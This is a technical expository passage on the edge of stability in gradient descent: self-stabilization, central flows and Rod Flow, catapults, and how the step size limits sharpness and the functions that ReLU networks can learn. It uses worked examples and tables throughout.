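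Finally, the feedback can be too slow if sharpness starts far above the threshold. In the two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x, the sharpness at (10, 0.1) is about five times the threshold for η = 0.1. Starting from (10, 0.1001), the error grows about ninefold per step at first, and after seven steps both weights are in the thousands. Flatter solutions exist, but gradient descent overshoots them. Damian and colleagues suggest this may be why *warmup*, gradually increasing the step size at the start of training, makes larger step sizes usable. Each small increase puts the sharpness only slightly above the new threshold, and self-stabilization can then bring it down.

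### What Damian and colleagues proved and tested

Their theorem compares gradient descent with a reference path that never leaves the region where sharpness is at most 2/η. Up to small errors,

loss = loss on the reference path + x²/η

sharpness = 2/η + y + a term that alternates in sign with x

Here x and y come from a version of the update rules in which α and β change along the path. In the worked example, the extra loss x²/η is 0.01 at the balance point and about 0.09 when the oscillation peaks. The theorem also bounds how far the weights deviate from the reference path.

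It has several conditions:

- Only one eigenvalue is at the threshold. The second largest must stay below c/η for some fixed c less than 2.
- Progressive sharpening continues along the reference path. In other words, α stays positive, and the gradients of loss and sharpness remain substantially opposed.
- The fourth derivatives of the loss are not too large compared with the third, and the loss is well behaved in directions other than u.
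- The predicted oscillation never becomes very small compared with δ.
- The number of steps is at most of order 1/ε, where ε = η√α.

The theorem's limit on the number of steps means it covers only a limited number of cycles, however small ε is, because a small cycle around the balance point takes about 4.4/ε steps. In the worked example, where ε is 0.1, that is about 44 steps. Damian and colleagues acknowledge that their result isn't enough to show that training eventually converges.

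The theorem assumes progressive sharpening, so it explains why sharpness stays near the threshold but not why it rises that far. Litman makes this criticism of existing explanations in general. The gap is real, but the feedback would work the same way whatever made sharpness rise.

Damian and colleagues tested their predictions on a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with three layers and trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also tested a two-layer Transformer that classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and they trained all three networks with squared error. The equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the reference path, including individual spikes. Gradient flow, by contrast, moved steadily away from gradient descent's path. After a few cycles, the oscillations settled at the balance point, with a width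 close to the predicted δ.

These predictions cover only part of training. Damian and colleagues stopped each run once the second eigenvalue reached 1.9/η, to ensure that the theorem's first condition held.

In some other runs, especially with a ResNet or with logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy), the fourth derivatives were too large for the theorem. Damian and colleagues extended the equations to cover valley walls that aren't parabolas. The extension also gives a reason why sharpness hovers noticeably above 2/η with cross-entropy, which was a puzzle in 2021. For gradient descent to jump back and forth between x = δ and x = −δ, the slope at each end must have size 2δ/η. On a parabola, the slope is Sδ, so the sharpness S must be 2/η. If the walls steepen faster than a parabola's, the curvature at the ends is greater than the slope divided by δ, so the measured sharpness is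 above 2/η. If the walls flatten out, it is below.

The extension also bears on a rival explanation. Some earlier analyses proposed that training doesn't diverge because the walls flatten out, which would stop a wide oscillation from growing even if the sharpness at the center never changed. Damian and colleagues usually found flattening walls when training first became unstable, but the walls later tended to steepen, and training still didn't diverge. In their equations, a steady oscillation has width δ whatever the shape of the walls, because at any other width the sharpness would keep rising or falling.

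### Several directions at once

The period with only one eigenvalue at the threshold is usually temporary. In the Vision Transformer example from Cohen and colleagues' central-flow paper, it lasted from about step 2,900 to step 3,600, when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold. From then on, gradient descent oscillated along both eigenvectors at once. The feedback still holds both eigenvalues near 2/η, but the oscillations no longer settle down.

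Berthier explains why by extending the update rules to any number of directions. When k eigenvalues are at the threshold, the oscillation has k components, one for each direction. Because the directions can interact, the curvature within them is a symmetric k × k matrix with k(k + 1)/2 independent entries. When k = 1, one component has to hold one entry steady, so a balance point exists. When k = 2, two components would have to hold three entries steady, which is generally impossible. The oscillation must therefore keep changing direction, so that its effect balances progressive sharpening on average but never at a single moment.

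He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images and saw this pattern. The swings in sharpness shrank while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then grew and stayed larger after a second eigenvalue reached it. His derivation assumes that the loss is a steep valley with a gently sloping floor, and he describes its results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

Predicting each swing is much harder in this regime. Cohen and colleagues point out that the number of interacting quantities grows with the square of k and that the behavior is often chaotic. Their central flow therefore averages over the oscillations instead of tracking them.

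### Proofs near the set of minima

Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, proved that oscillation reduces sharpness in a different setting, where training has already reached the set of zero-loss solutions. There, the gradient of the loss is zero, so α is zero and nothing drives the sharpness up. If the sharpness is below 2/η, ordinary gradient descent converges, so they studied two modified versions that keep oscillating.

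The first is *normalized gradient descent*, which divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length η. The second is ordinary gradient descent on the square root of the loss. Near a minimum the loss resembles a parabola, so its square root resembles a V, whose slope doesn't shrink toward the bottom.

The loss L(p, q) = (1 + p²)q² shows how oscillation can reduce sharpness. Every point with q = 0 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is 2(1 + p²), which is lowest at p = 0. Normalized gradient descent with η = 0.01 repeatedly crosses the line q = 0, and each step also moves p slightly toward zero. At p = 1, this drift averages only 0.000025 per step. It is proportional to η², so halving the step size makes it four times slower.

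For both modified versions, Arora and colleagues proved that as η goes to zero, the path approaches a smooth flow that moves along the set of minima and reduces sharpness. The proof requires occasionally adding tiny random noise to the weights. They believe only the proof needs this noise, since their experiments matched the predictions without it.

The push along the valley is the same as in self-stabilization, but no progressive sharpening opposes it, so the sharpness keeps falling instead of hovering at a fixed value. The effective step size of normalized gradient descent is η divided by the length of the gradient. This step size grows as the gradient shrinks, so the threshold falls until it reaches the sharpness. The theorem therefore proves that oscillation reduces sharpness in this setting, but it doesn't describe the usual edge of stability, in which sharpness rises to a fixed threshold.

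MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, later obtained results for ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size. Their setting is squared error with a single training example, and it includes the two-weight model above, whose flattest solution, (1, 1), has a sharpness of 2. That makes η = 1 the critical step size. For starting points close enough to the solutions, there are three cases:

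- Below the critical step size, any instability is temporary. Gradient descent moves to a flatter part of the set of solutions and then converges, usually before it reaches the flattest one.
- Exactly at the critical step size, the oscillation never quite stops, but it fades slowly as the weights approach (1, 1).
- Slightly above it, no solution is stable. The weights end up jumping forever between two points on either side of (1, 1).

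## How does the step size change the path and the end point of training?

The feedback lets sharpness rise above 2/η only briefly. Over longer periods, full-batch gradient descent therefore behaves roughly as if it were minimizing L(w) under the constraint S(w) ≤ 2/η, an interpretation Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2021. The step size doesn't appear in the loss function, but it limits the region in which training can find a low loss.

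### From feedback to constraint

Suppose one eigenvalue has reached the threshold, so the weights swing from side to side along the sharpest direction u. At a displacement x from the center of the oscillation, the gradient is about ∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S, where L, S and their gradients refer to the center. In their paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues average this over many steps. The middle term cancels and the last becomes ½σ²∇S, where σ², the average of x², is the variance of the oscillation. The center therefore moves according to

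dw/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

Here t is gradient-flow time. With σ² = 0 this would be gradient flow.

It remains to find σ². By the chain rule, the sharpness at the center changes at the rate α − ½σ²β, where α = −∇L·∇S is the rate of progressive sharpening and β = ‖∇S‖², as before. In experiments, sharpness neither rises nor falls for long once it has reached the threshold. Only one variance is consistent with that:

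σ² = 2α/β

This is the square of the width at Damian and colleagues' balance point. But here the oscillation doesn't have to sit still at that width, as long as its square has the right average. Substituting σ² into the first equation gives

dw/dt = −(∇L − c∇S), with c = (∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖²

The term c∇S is the part of the loss gradient that lies along ∇S. The equation, which is the central flow for one eigenvalue, projects out this part and keeps the rest, so the center moves downhill on the loss without changing the sharpness. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, α is negative and the formula would give a negative variance, which is impossible. In that case σ² is zero, and training follows the gradient-flow path away from the threshold.

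In the worked example from the previous section, the loss was ½(200 + 1414p)x² − 0.0707p − q, with a sharpness threshold of 200. On the valley floor, the loss gradient is −0.0707 along p and −1 along q, and only p affects the sharpness. The central flow therefore holds p at zero and lets q rise by 0.01 per step. Over the 69 steps of the first cycle, its loss falls by 0.69, the same as gradient descent's, while σ stays at 0.01. Over the same period, gradient flow would also increase p, taking the sharpness to 269. Because it follows the whole gradient, it lowers the loss by 1.005 per unit of time instead of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss never rises along the central flow and never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

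When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix of variances and covariances, Σ, replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues require that Σ stop these eigenvalues from rising further, that it contain oscillation only along their eigenvectors, and that it be a valid covariance matrix, with no negative variances. Only one Σ meets these conditions, and a computer can find it by solving a semidefinite complementarity problem. Similar problems arise in contact mechanics, where an object presses against a surface and slides along it, much as the central flow does at the boundary of the stable region, the set of weights with S ≤ 2/η.

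The step size η determines how much gradient-flow time each step covers, which affects only the speed of training. It also determines the size of the stable region, which affects the path. A larger η covers more time per step but shrinks the stable region. In full-batch training, the first effect usually outweighs the second, so training takes fewer steps. With cross-entropy on the small tanh network, Cohen and colleagues needed 3,700 steps at a step size where sharpness never reached the threshold and 1,000 at a larger one where it did.

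This is constrained minimization only in a local sense. The central flow follows the steepest allowed route from its starting point, so it can end where lowering the loss further would also raise the sharpness, even if a better solution exists elsewhere in the allowed region.

### Does training really follow this path?

The derivation assumes that sharpness levels off, so observing this doesn't support the derivation. A better test is whether the central flow correctly predicts the path of the weights. Runs at different step sizes follow the same gradient-flow path until each reaches its own sharpness threshold, as the sharpness curves in the 2021 experiments suggested. After that, the central flow and gradient flow predict different paths.

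Cohen and colleagues compared gradient descent with gradient flow and the central flow on the Vision Transformer with η = 0.01, whose sharpness reaches the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900. From then on, gradient descent moved far from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow. Gradient flow was closer for a short time after step 2,900, because the central flow reduces sharpness at once, while gradient descent's oscillations must grow first. The central flow also predicted the size of these oscillations. In a stretch with three eigenvalues at the threshold, the oscillations looked erratic, but their average squares along all three directions matched Σ. This is strong evidence, since nobody fitted Σ to the observed oscillations.

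The match held across several architectures, but it got worse as the step size grew. Large loss spikes can also make the prediction less accurate. On some tasks, higher-order terms make Σ slightly wrong, and the errors build up over a long run. Both problems seem more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

In a more direct test, Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network at η = 2/200 until the sharpness had settled at 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at iteration 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300. The larger step size had therefore been keeping the sharpness at 200, even though the network still tended to sharpen.

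The central flow still lacks a rigorous derivation. The usual way to justify a differential equation is to let η go to zero, but then the threshold goes to infinity and training never reaches it. Berthier instead keeps η fixed and splits the loss into a steep valley and a gentle slope of size ε along its floor. As ε shrinks, the motion separates into three speeds. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the cycles of self-stabilization take about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor, which the central flow describes, takes about 1/ε steps. Berthier matches terms of equal size but doesn't bound the error, and he assumes that the path stays close to the stable region. His example without a sideways slope, where sharpness overshot and training diverged, violates that assumption, and the central flow fails there.

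### Which minima are left?

A model that multiplies its input by two weights, x and y, shows how the constraint affects the end point. With the loss ½(xy − 1)², the minima are the points where xy = 1, and the sharpness at each is x² + y². At the minimum (5, 0.2), the sharpness is 25.04.

With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. A small error in xy near the minimum at (5, 0.2) changes sign and grows by half at every step, so gradient descent can't settle there. With η = 0.05, the threshold is 40 and the error shrinks to about a quarter of its size at every step. The landscape is the same in both cases, including the volume of low-loss weights around this minimum.

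| Step size | Threshold | Stable minima, for positive x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | x between 0.16 and 6.32 |
| 0.1 | 20 | x between 0.22 and 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 4 | x between 0.52 and 1.93 |
| close to 1 | close to 2 | only points near (1, 1) |

Gonon, Mușat and colleagues (2026), in *minimal sharpness and l2 norm at stable learning rates*, cite a 2025 theorem by Bolte, Le and Pauwels. It applies to a large class of losses, those that are twice differentiable and semi-algebraic, meaning that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe them. For almost every step size η and starting point, if gradient descent converges, every eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end point is between 0 and 2/η. The theorem doesn't determine which of the minima that satisfy this bound training reaches.

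On the toy loss, gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, so the starting point alone determines where it ends. Gonon and colleagues show that each step of gradient descent multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)². As long as the error is not too large, this moves the weights toward the balanced solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are also the flattest. The effect is proportional to η² and to the squared error, so it is negligible for small steps near the curve of minima.

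Gonon and colleagues ran gradient descent from a grid of starting points within a distance of 3 from the origin. The median final sharpness was close to 2, the lowest possible value, at every stable step size they tried. The small starting weights partly explain this, since gradient flow from the same disk would end at a median sharpness of only about 3. Almost no runs spent their late phase near the threshold when η was below 0.9, but nearly all did when η was close to 1, where the threshold itself is close to 2. In the toy loss, the threshold therefore limits the final sharpness but nothing pushes the sharpness up to that limit, whereas this push is a central feature of network training.

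### Starting above the threshold

The table below shows gradient descent with η = 0.1 from (5, 0.21), just beside the minimum that is too sharp to be stable at this step size. The last column equals the sharpness once xy is close to 1.

| Step | xy | Loss | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.00125 | 25.04 |
| 6 | 1.58 | 0.17 | 25.09 |
| 9 | −0.89 | 1.78 | 24.29 |
| 12 | 5.09 | 8.38 | 21.47 |
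| 14 | 3.16 | 2.34 | 14.83 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 12.92 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 12.83 |

The loss increases more than six-thousandfold before it falls, and training ends near (3.57, 0.28). With η = 0.05, the same start leads straight to (5, 0.2). This escape from a sharp region through a large temporary rise in the loss is called a catapult, after a 2020 paper by Lewkowycz and colleagues. It works by the same feedback as self-stabilization. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, distinguish the two by timing. A catapult at the start of training is a single large event, while at the edge of stability progressive sharpening keeps pushing the sharpness back over the threshold, triggering a series of smaller catapults.

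The final sharpness in the table is far below the threshold of 20. When x² + y² falls to 20, the error is so large that the weights keep moving toward flatter minima for several more steps. Training can therefore end at a much flatter minimum after a catapult than the constraint requires.

The same step size can also make training diverge, as it did from (10, 0.1001), where the sharpness is about five times the threshold. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) cites proofs that gradient descent on this type of loss converges for step sizes up to 4 divided by the sharpness, which means the starting sharpness can be up to about twice the threshold.

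### What a schedule does

People usually change the step size during training according to a schedule. Increasing the step size shrinks the stable region and can force the weights out of a place where they had settled. Reducing it enlarges the region and has both a fast effect and a slow one.

If the sharpness is exactly 200 when the step size is cut from 2/200 to 2/300, the quadratic approximation gives a multiplier along the sharpest direction that changes from −1 to −1/3, so after five steps the oscillation is less than 1% of its former width. The loss quickly drops by about σ²/η, where η is the old step size, which is the amount the oscillation had been adding. The sharpness then slowly climbs toward 300. Much of a sudden drop in the loss after a cut may therefore come from the weights settling onto the valley floor, rather than from the network suddenly learning something. Cohen and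 colleagues point out that the loss along the central flow is similar to the loss after such a cut and to the loss at a running average of the weights.

The order of the step sizes also matters. On the toy loss, if training starts from (5, 0.21) with η = 0.05 and later switches to 0.1, the minimum near (5, 0.2) becomes unstable, and almost any disturbance then sends the weights to a flatter one. If training starts from the same point with 0.1 and later switches to 0.05, the weights stay near (3.57, 0.28) because the loss there is already zero. Reducing the step size permits sharper solutions but doesn't move the weights back to one. In a network that is still learning, however, progressive sharpening can increase the sharpness after the reduction, so an early period of large steps doesn't guarantee a flat final solution.

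### Why a small correction to gradient flow isn't enough

There is an older way to put the step size into a differential equation. In 2021, Barrett and Dherin argued that gradient descent follows gradient flow more closely if the loss is replaced by

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The extra term penalizes steep regions of the loss more heavily as the step size grows. It comes from an expansion in powers of η that breaks down before training reaches the threshold, so it does not explain the missing bias, though the two look similar.

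A one-dimensional quadratic with curvature S shows where. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 1 − ηS. A smooth flow that passes through the same points must shrink the weight at the rate −ln(1 − ηS) per step. Expanding this gives

ηS + (ηS)²/2 + (ηS)³/3 + …

The first term is gradient flow and the second is Barrett and Dherin's correction. At ηS = 0.5, the correction moves the multiplier from 0.61 to 0.54, closer to the true value of 0.5. But the series converges only for ηS below 1, as Regis and Chewi explain. Above 1, the weight changes sign at every step, which no equation of this kind can reproduce. At the threshold, where ηS = 2, the true multiplier is −1, so the oscillation keeps its size. The corrected flow gives 0.02, which would mean the oscillation dies out almost at once.

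The correction also does not rule out any solution. At a zero-loss point the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too, however sharp the point is. On the toy loss, (5, 0.2) remains a minimum of the corrected loss at every step size. Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness in networks. The correction improved slightly on gradient flow below the threshold but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy arises.

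Rod Flow avoids the problem by treating two consecutive weight settings as the ends of a rod, rather than trying to pass through each one. The rod's center moves according to the average of the gradients at its two ends. Marion's Edge Flow also uses this equation. A second equation governs the rod's length and direction by tracking the product of the half-length vector with itself, which stays the same when the rod flips end over end. The rod shrinks in the sharpest direction below the threshold, but above it the rod grows until its ends reach places where the landscape differs enough to stop the growth.

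Unlike the central flow, Rod Flow has a separate equation for the length of the rod, so it doesn't need to impose the condition that sharpness stays at 2/η. It also uses gradients at the points gradient descent visits, while the central flow uses a Taylor expansion around the center. On the loss √(1 + (xy)²), whose minima lie along the axes, Rod Flow precisely reproduced gradient descent's bouncing, while the central flow slid along the boundary of the stable region. The comparison was closer on three small networks. Rod Flow did better on the convolutional network and somewhat worse on the fully connected network and the Transformer. Both were far more accurate than gradient flow.

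Regis and Chewi started those network comparisons only after gradient descent had settled at the edge of stability. The original equations could not follow the transition into it because they included the steady drift along the valley in the rod's length. A later paper, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), removes the drift, and the new equations follow gradient descent through the transition. They also require a minimum rod length. In a real run, rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ keep the oscillation from dying out while sharpness is below the threshold. Without a similar minimum in the equations, the rod becomes so short that self-stabilization starts too late.

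The same paper explains that Rod Flow averages over the jumps across the valley but keeps the slower swings in sharpness, and that averaging over those swings as well gives the central flow. Rod Flow is better for predicting a particular loss spike, but the central flow is simpler for studying where training ends up, and its constraint is explicit.

### What has been proved, and where the constraint stops binding

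These flows are approximations, and neither comes with a proof that gradient descent on a real network converges. Such proofs, including MacDonald and colleagues' results for squared error, exist only for special losses.

Gan proves convergence for losses of the form l(xy), where l is a function of one variable with a minimum. Let l₂, l₃ and l₄ be its second, third and fourth derivatives there. The *product-stability* is

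A = 3l₃² − l₂l₄

If A is positive, the step size is small enough and the starting point is close to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above the threshold, gradient descent converges. If the initial sharpness is also a certain margin above the threshold, the final sharpness is approximately

2/η − (3l₂⁴/A)η

For the loss (x²y² − 1)², which corresponds to a four-layer linear network with its weights tied in pairs, l₂ is 8 and A is 1,536. With η = 0.01, the final sharpness should be about 199.92, just under the threshold of 200.

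The condition on A also explains why the toy loss behaved differently. When A is positive, an oscillation slightly above the threshold settles into jumps between two points. The pair then drifts slowly toward flatter minima and stops almost as soon as it reaches stable ones. For squared error in xy, A is zero and no such pair exists, so the oscillation keeps growing until it overshoots the boundary by a wide margin. Gan shows that A is positive for two-class cross-entropy, including with soft labels such as "90% cat", which give the loss a finite minimum. In a small tanh network, a version of A for many weights was also positive while sharpness hovered at the threshold. The theorem is local and doesn't cover how training reaches the threshold.

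If a network can classify every example correctly, cross-entropy with hard labels has no minimum at finite weights, and the sharpness eventually falls, as it did late in training in the 2021 experiments. Once the sharpness is well below 2/η, the constraint no longer binds and the central flow becomes ordinary gradient flow. So even if such a run ends with low sharpness, the step size may have changed its path earlier.

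Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with the loss e^(−x)y². The valley floor is the line y = 0, where the sharpness is 2e^(−x), so the valley flattens as x grows. With a step size of η = 2, the stability threshold 2/η is 1. Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0.1, where the valley's sharpness is 2, and the first three steps take y to −0.3, 0.88 and −2.0. These swings increase x, and after four steps x is 3.3 and the valley's sharpness is 0.07. The sharpness never rises again because this loss has no progressive sharpening.

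Tarmoun and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers trained with logistic or cross-entropy loss, if a straight boundary can separate the classes and the data are suitably symmetric. They bound how fast the oscillations die out and how fast the weights grow. Whatever the step size, the weights approach the max-margin direction, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. But large steps can leave errors in other directions, and in some datasets they amplify these errors during the unstable phase. The errors shrink relative to the growing weights but need not disappear in any finite number of steps, so the step size can change the result of any run that stops.

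## Does the step size select different functions, or only different weights?

Many weight settings compute the same function, so a larger step size might change which of them gradient descent reaches without changing the network's predictions.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) challenged the popular idea that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. It showed that two settings of the weights can compute the same function but have very different sharpness. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, multiplying the first-layer weights θ₁ by any positive number k and dividing the second-layer weights θ₂ by k leaves the function unchanged.

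The Hessian's entries for pairs of first-layer weights shrink by a factor of k², and its entries for pairs of second-layer weights grow by the same factor. With k = 10, the curvature along the second-layer weights is a hundred times higher, although the predictions are the same. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in such a network, there is an arbitrarily sharp minimum that computes the same function. Low sharpness therefore can't be necessary for good generalization.

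*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) replies that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the same objection would count against training with gradients at all. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't settle what the step size does. Gradient descent does behave differently at (kθ₁, θ₂/k), and the worry is that this difference has no effect on the function.

In some models, the step size can select only different weights, not different functions. Every minimum of the toy loss ½(xy − 1)² computes the same function. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* that this is also true of the deep linear networks studied in an earlier analysis, so the special properties of the flattest minima reported there are only properties of the weights.

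### The flattest weights for a function

Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can make it. Let A be the largest curvature along the first-layer weights alone and B the largest along the second-layer weights alone. Multiplying the first-layer weights by k and dividing the second-layer weights by k changes these curvatures to A/k² and k²B. The sharpness is at least as large as either one, and their product is still AB, so the sharpness is always at least √(AB).

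One way around the objection is to take, for each function that fits the data, the lowest sharpness among all the weight settings that compute it. This is the function's minimal sharpness. Gradient descent with step size η can stably converge to the function only if its minimal sharpness is at most 2/η. If it is higher, rescaling the weights cannot make the function stable. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) likewise defines a function as stable if at least one of its weight settings is stable.

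Minimal sharpness depends on the architecture and the training data as well as the function. Suppose a linear network has L layers with one weight each and is trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1. To fit the example, the weights must multiply to 1, and the sharpness is then the sum of 1/wᵢ² over the layers. This sum is lowest when every weight is 1, and it then equals L. So f(x) = x has a minimal sharpness of 2 in a two-layer network and 10 in a ten-layer one. With η = 0.5, the threshold is 4, so gradient descent can settle on this function only in the two-layer network. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses a one-dimensional example of this kind to explain why its bound on minimal sharpness grows linearly with depth.

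The step size can select between functions only if several functions fit the data and differ in minimal sharpness. Even then, the threshold only rules out some of those functions.

### Networks with a single input

Mulayoff and colleagues worked out the case of a network with one number as input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared error. The graph of such a network consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each kink is a place where a hidden unit switches on or off. The second derivative f″ is zero along the pieces and concentrated at the kinks, so integrating |f″| adds up all the changes in slope. They proved that if the network fits every training example exactly and the solution is stable at step size η, then

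∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The larger the step size, the less the function can bend. The weight g(x) determines how much a bend at x counts, and it depends only on the training inputs. It is the smaller of two values, one for the inputs to the right of x and one for those to the left. Each value is P²m√(1 + x̄²), where P is the fraction of training inputs on that side, m is their average distance from x, and x̄ is their average value.

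The bound follows from a short calculation. When the network fits the data exactly, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average gradient of its output, where the average is over the training inputs. The bias added to the output contributes 1 to this squared length. Now take a hidden unit with input weight a and output weight b that switches on to the right of a kink at t. It adds ab(x − t) to the output there. The output's average rate of change is Pam with respect to b, Pbx̄ with respect to a, and Pb with respect to the unit's own bias. The unit therefore contributes

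P²a²m² + P²b²(1 + x̄²) ≥ 2|ab| · P²m√(1 + x̄²)

because p² + q² is never less than 2pq. Rescaling the unit changes the left side but not the right, since |ab| is the change in slope at the kink. Adding up the units gives

minimal sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx

and requiring this to be at most 2/η gives the theorem.

For example, let the training inputs be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with target 0. A flat line fits them perfectly. So does a function that is zero except for a triangular spike, 1 unit high and half a unit wide, centered between two neighboring inputs. Its slope changes by 4, 8 and 4 at the spike's three kinks.

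| Function | ∫ \|f″\|g dx | Minimal sharpness is at least | Unstable for η above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Spike between 0 and 1 | 4.61 | 10.2 | 0.20 |
| Spike between 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 2.4 | 0.82 |
| Spike beyond 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At η = 0.3, gradient descent can't settle on the function with the spike between 0 and 1, however the weights are scaled, so the step size limits the function itself. But the same step size allows the same spike between 1 and 2, where fewer training inputs lie on one side of it. A spike beyond the last training input adds nothing to the bound, because the units that produce it can be off for all the training data.

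The theorem assumes that no kink falls exactly on a training input. Very smooth solutions often break this assumption, so Mulayoff and colleagues proved a second version with an extra term. This term is small if the network has few surplus units relative to the number of examples.

They also trained networks from the same starting point with different step sizes. Larger steps led to smoother functions, especially near the center of the data, though the functions could still bend sharply outside it. In another run, they tripled the step size once training was near a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother function. For each final function, they computed the lowest sharpness among all weights that produce it. The theoretical bound was close to this value, and for large step sizes it was also close to the sharpness that training had reached. So in the runs with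 large steps, there was little room to meet the sharpness limit just by rescaling the weights.

### Several inputs and deeper networks

With two or more inputs, a hidden ReLU unit folds the function along a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Nacson and colleagues proved that the same limit, 1/η − ½, applies to the total weighted folding. The weight of each fold comes from the same formula as before, using the training inputs' positions along the direction perpendicular to the fold. They also found that larger step sizes gave functions with less weighted folding, both on 100 random examples with 20 inputs each and on handwritten zeros and ones.

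They also proved a partial converse, an upper bound on minimal sharpness. It implies that shallow networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth function that fits the data while remaining stable at some fixed step size. (The proof covers only odd numbers of inputs.)

However, shallow networks cannot learn some functions at a fixed step size. One is a pyramid, which equals 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| near the origin and 0 elsewhere. A shallow network with enough units can approximate it as closely as one likes, but its weighted folding grows without limit as the approximation improves, so the step size has to shrink toward zero. A network with two hidden layers can compute the pyramid exactly, and gradient descent converged to it at a fixed step size. The same step size can therefore rule out a function in one architecture but not in another, so it is risky to extend the shallow results to deep networks.

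*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) comes closer to a general result by showing that flat minima limit how steeply the function can change with its input. Nacson and colleagues note that this bound extends to deep networks but depends on the size of the first-layer weights, which can be large. Rescaling the weights can change that size without changing the function, so the bound is not purely a limit on functions.

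### When the labels are noisy

The previous bounds assume that the network fits every label exactly. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, removed this assumption for networks with one input. Their version is

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + M√(2L)

where L is the training loss and M is the largest absolute value of any input (or 1, if that is larger). It applies to any weights with sharpness at most 2/η at which the loss is twice differentiable, so training doesn't have to have converged.

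They then asked whether a stable network can memorize noise. Suppose the true function is zero, and n evenly spaced examples have labels with random errors of typical size σ. Neighboring labels differ by about σ over a distance of about 1/n, so a function that fits them all must have slopes of about σn. Its slope must also change sign at a large share of the n points, so its total bending is about σn². The bound allows only about 1/η, so gradient descent can't converge to an exact fit unless the step size η is at most of order 1/n², however many hidden units the network has. With twice as much data, the step size must be about four times smaller for memorization to remain possible.

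This is perhaps the clearest case in which the step size changes what a network can learn. Qiao and colleagues also proved that, away from the ends of the data, the squared error relative to the true function shrinks about as n^(−4/5). That is the best possible rate for the class of functions they consider, and methods that keep the network's features fixed can't do better than n^(−2/3). The proof requires the training error to be no larger than the noise. This held in their experiments, but they didn't prove that gradient descent achieves it. If the step size is too large, the true function may bend too much to be a stable solution.

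### Why the limit weakens in high dimensions

A spike near the edge of the data adds little to the sharpness, and when inputs have many dimensions, nearly all the data is near an edge. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) analyzed this effect in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*. For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the weight of a fold at distance t from the center behaves like (1 − t)^(d+2). Halfway out, the weight is 1/8 in one dimension but 1/4,096 in ten, where 99.9% of the ball's volume lies farther out.

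This lets a network fit noise with hidden units that are each active on only a few training examples. Such units can have large weights without adding much to the sharpness. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. They proved that the gap between training and test error still shrinks as data is added, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) for n examples in d dimensions. Halving the gap can thus take about 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 46,000 times as much in thirty. For solutions with small weights, which weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favors, the rate is about n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so about 16 times as much data is enough.

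They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. At η = 0.9, the sharpness oscillated around the threshold of 2.2, each unit was active on at most 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was about 1.1, roughly the variance of the noise. In a second run with η = 0.01 and weight decay, all the units stayed active and the error was 0.055. The first run shows that a network can overfit badly at the edge of stability. Because the runs differ in both step size and weight decay, they don't show that a smaller step size would help on its own.

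The constraint still applies to functions here, but it excludes far fewer of the bad ones. It is unclear how much this matters for real data, because Liang and colleagues' theory covers only two-layer networks and data spread evenly over a ball, and photographs are not spread that way.

### A small model in which the path matters

The step size can also affect the learned function by changing the path of training, even when the sharpness never reaches the threshold. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear model in which the coefficient of input i is a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. The model has more inputs than training examples, so many sets of coefficients fit the data. If gradient descent trained the coefficients directly, it would reach the same ones at any step size for which it converged.

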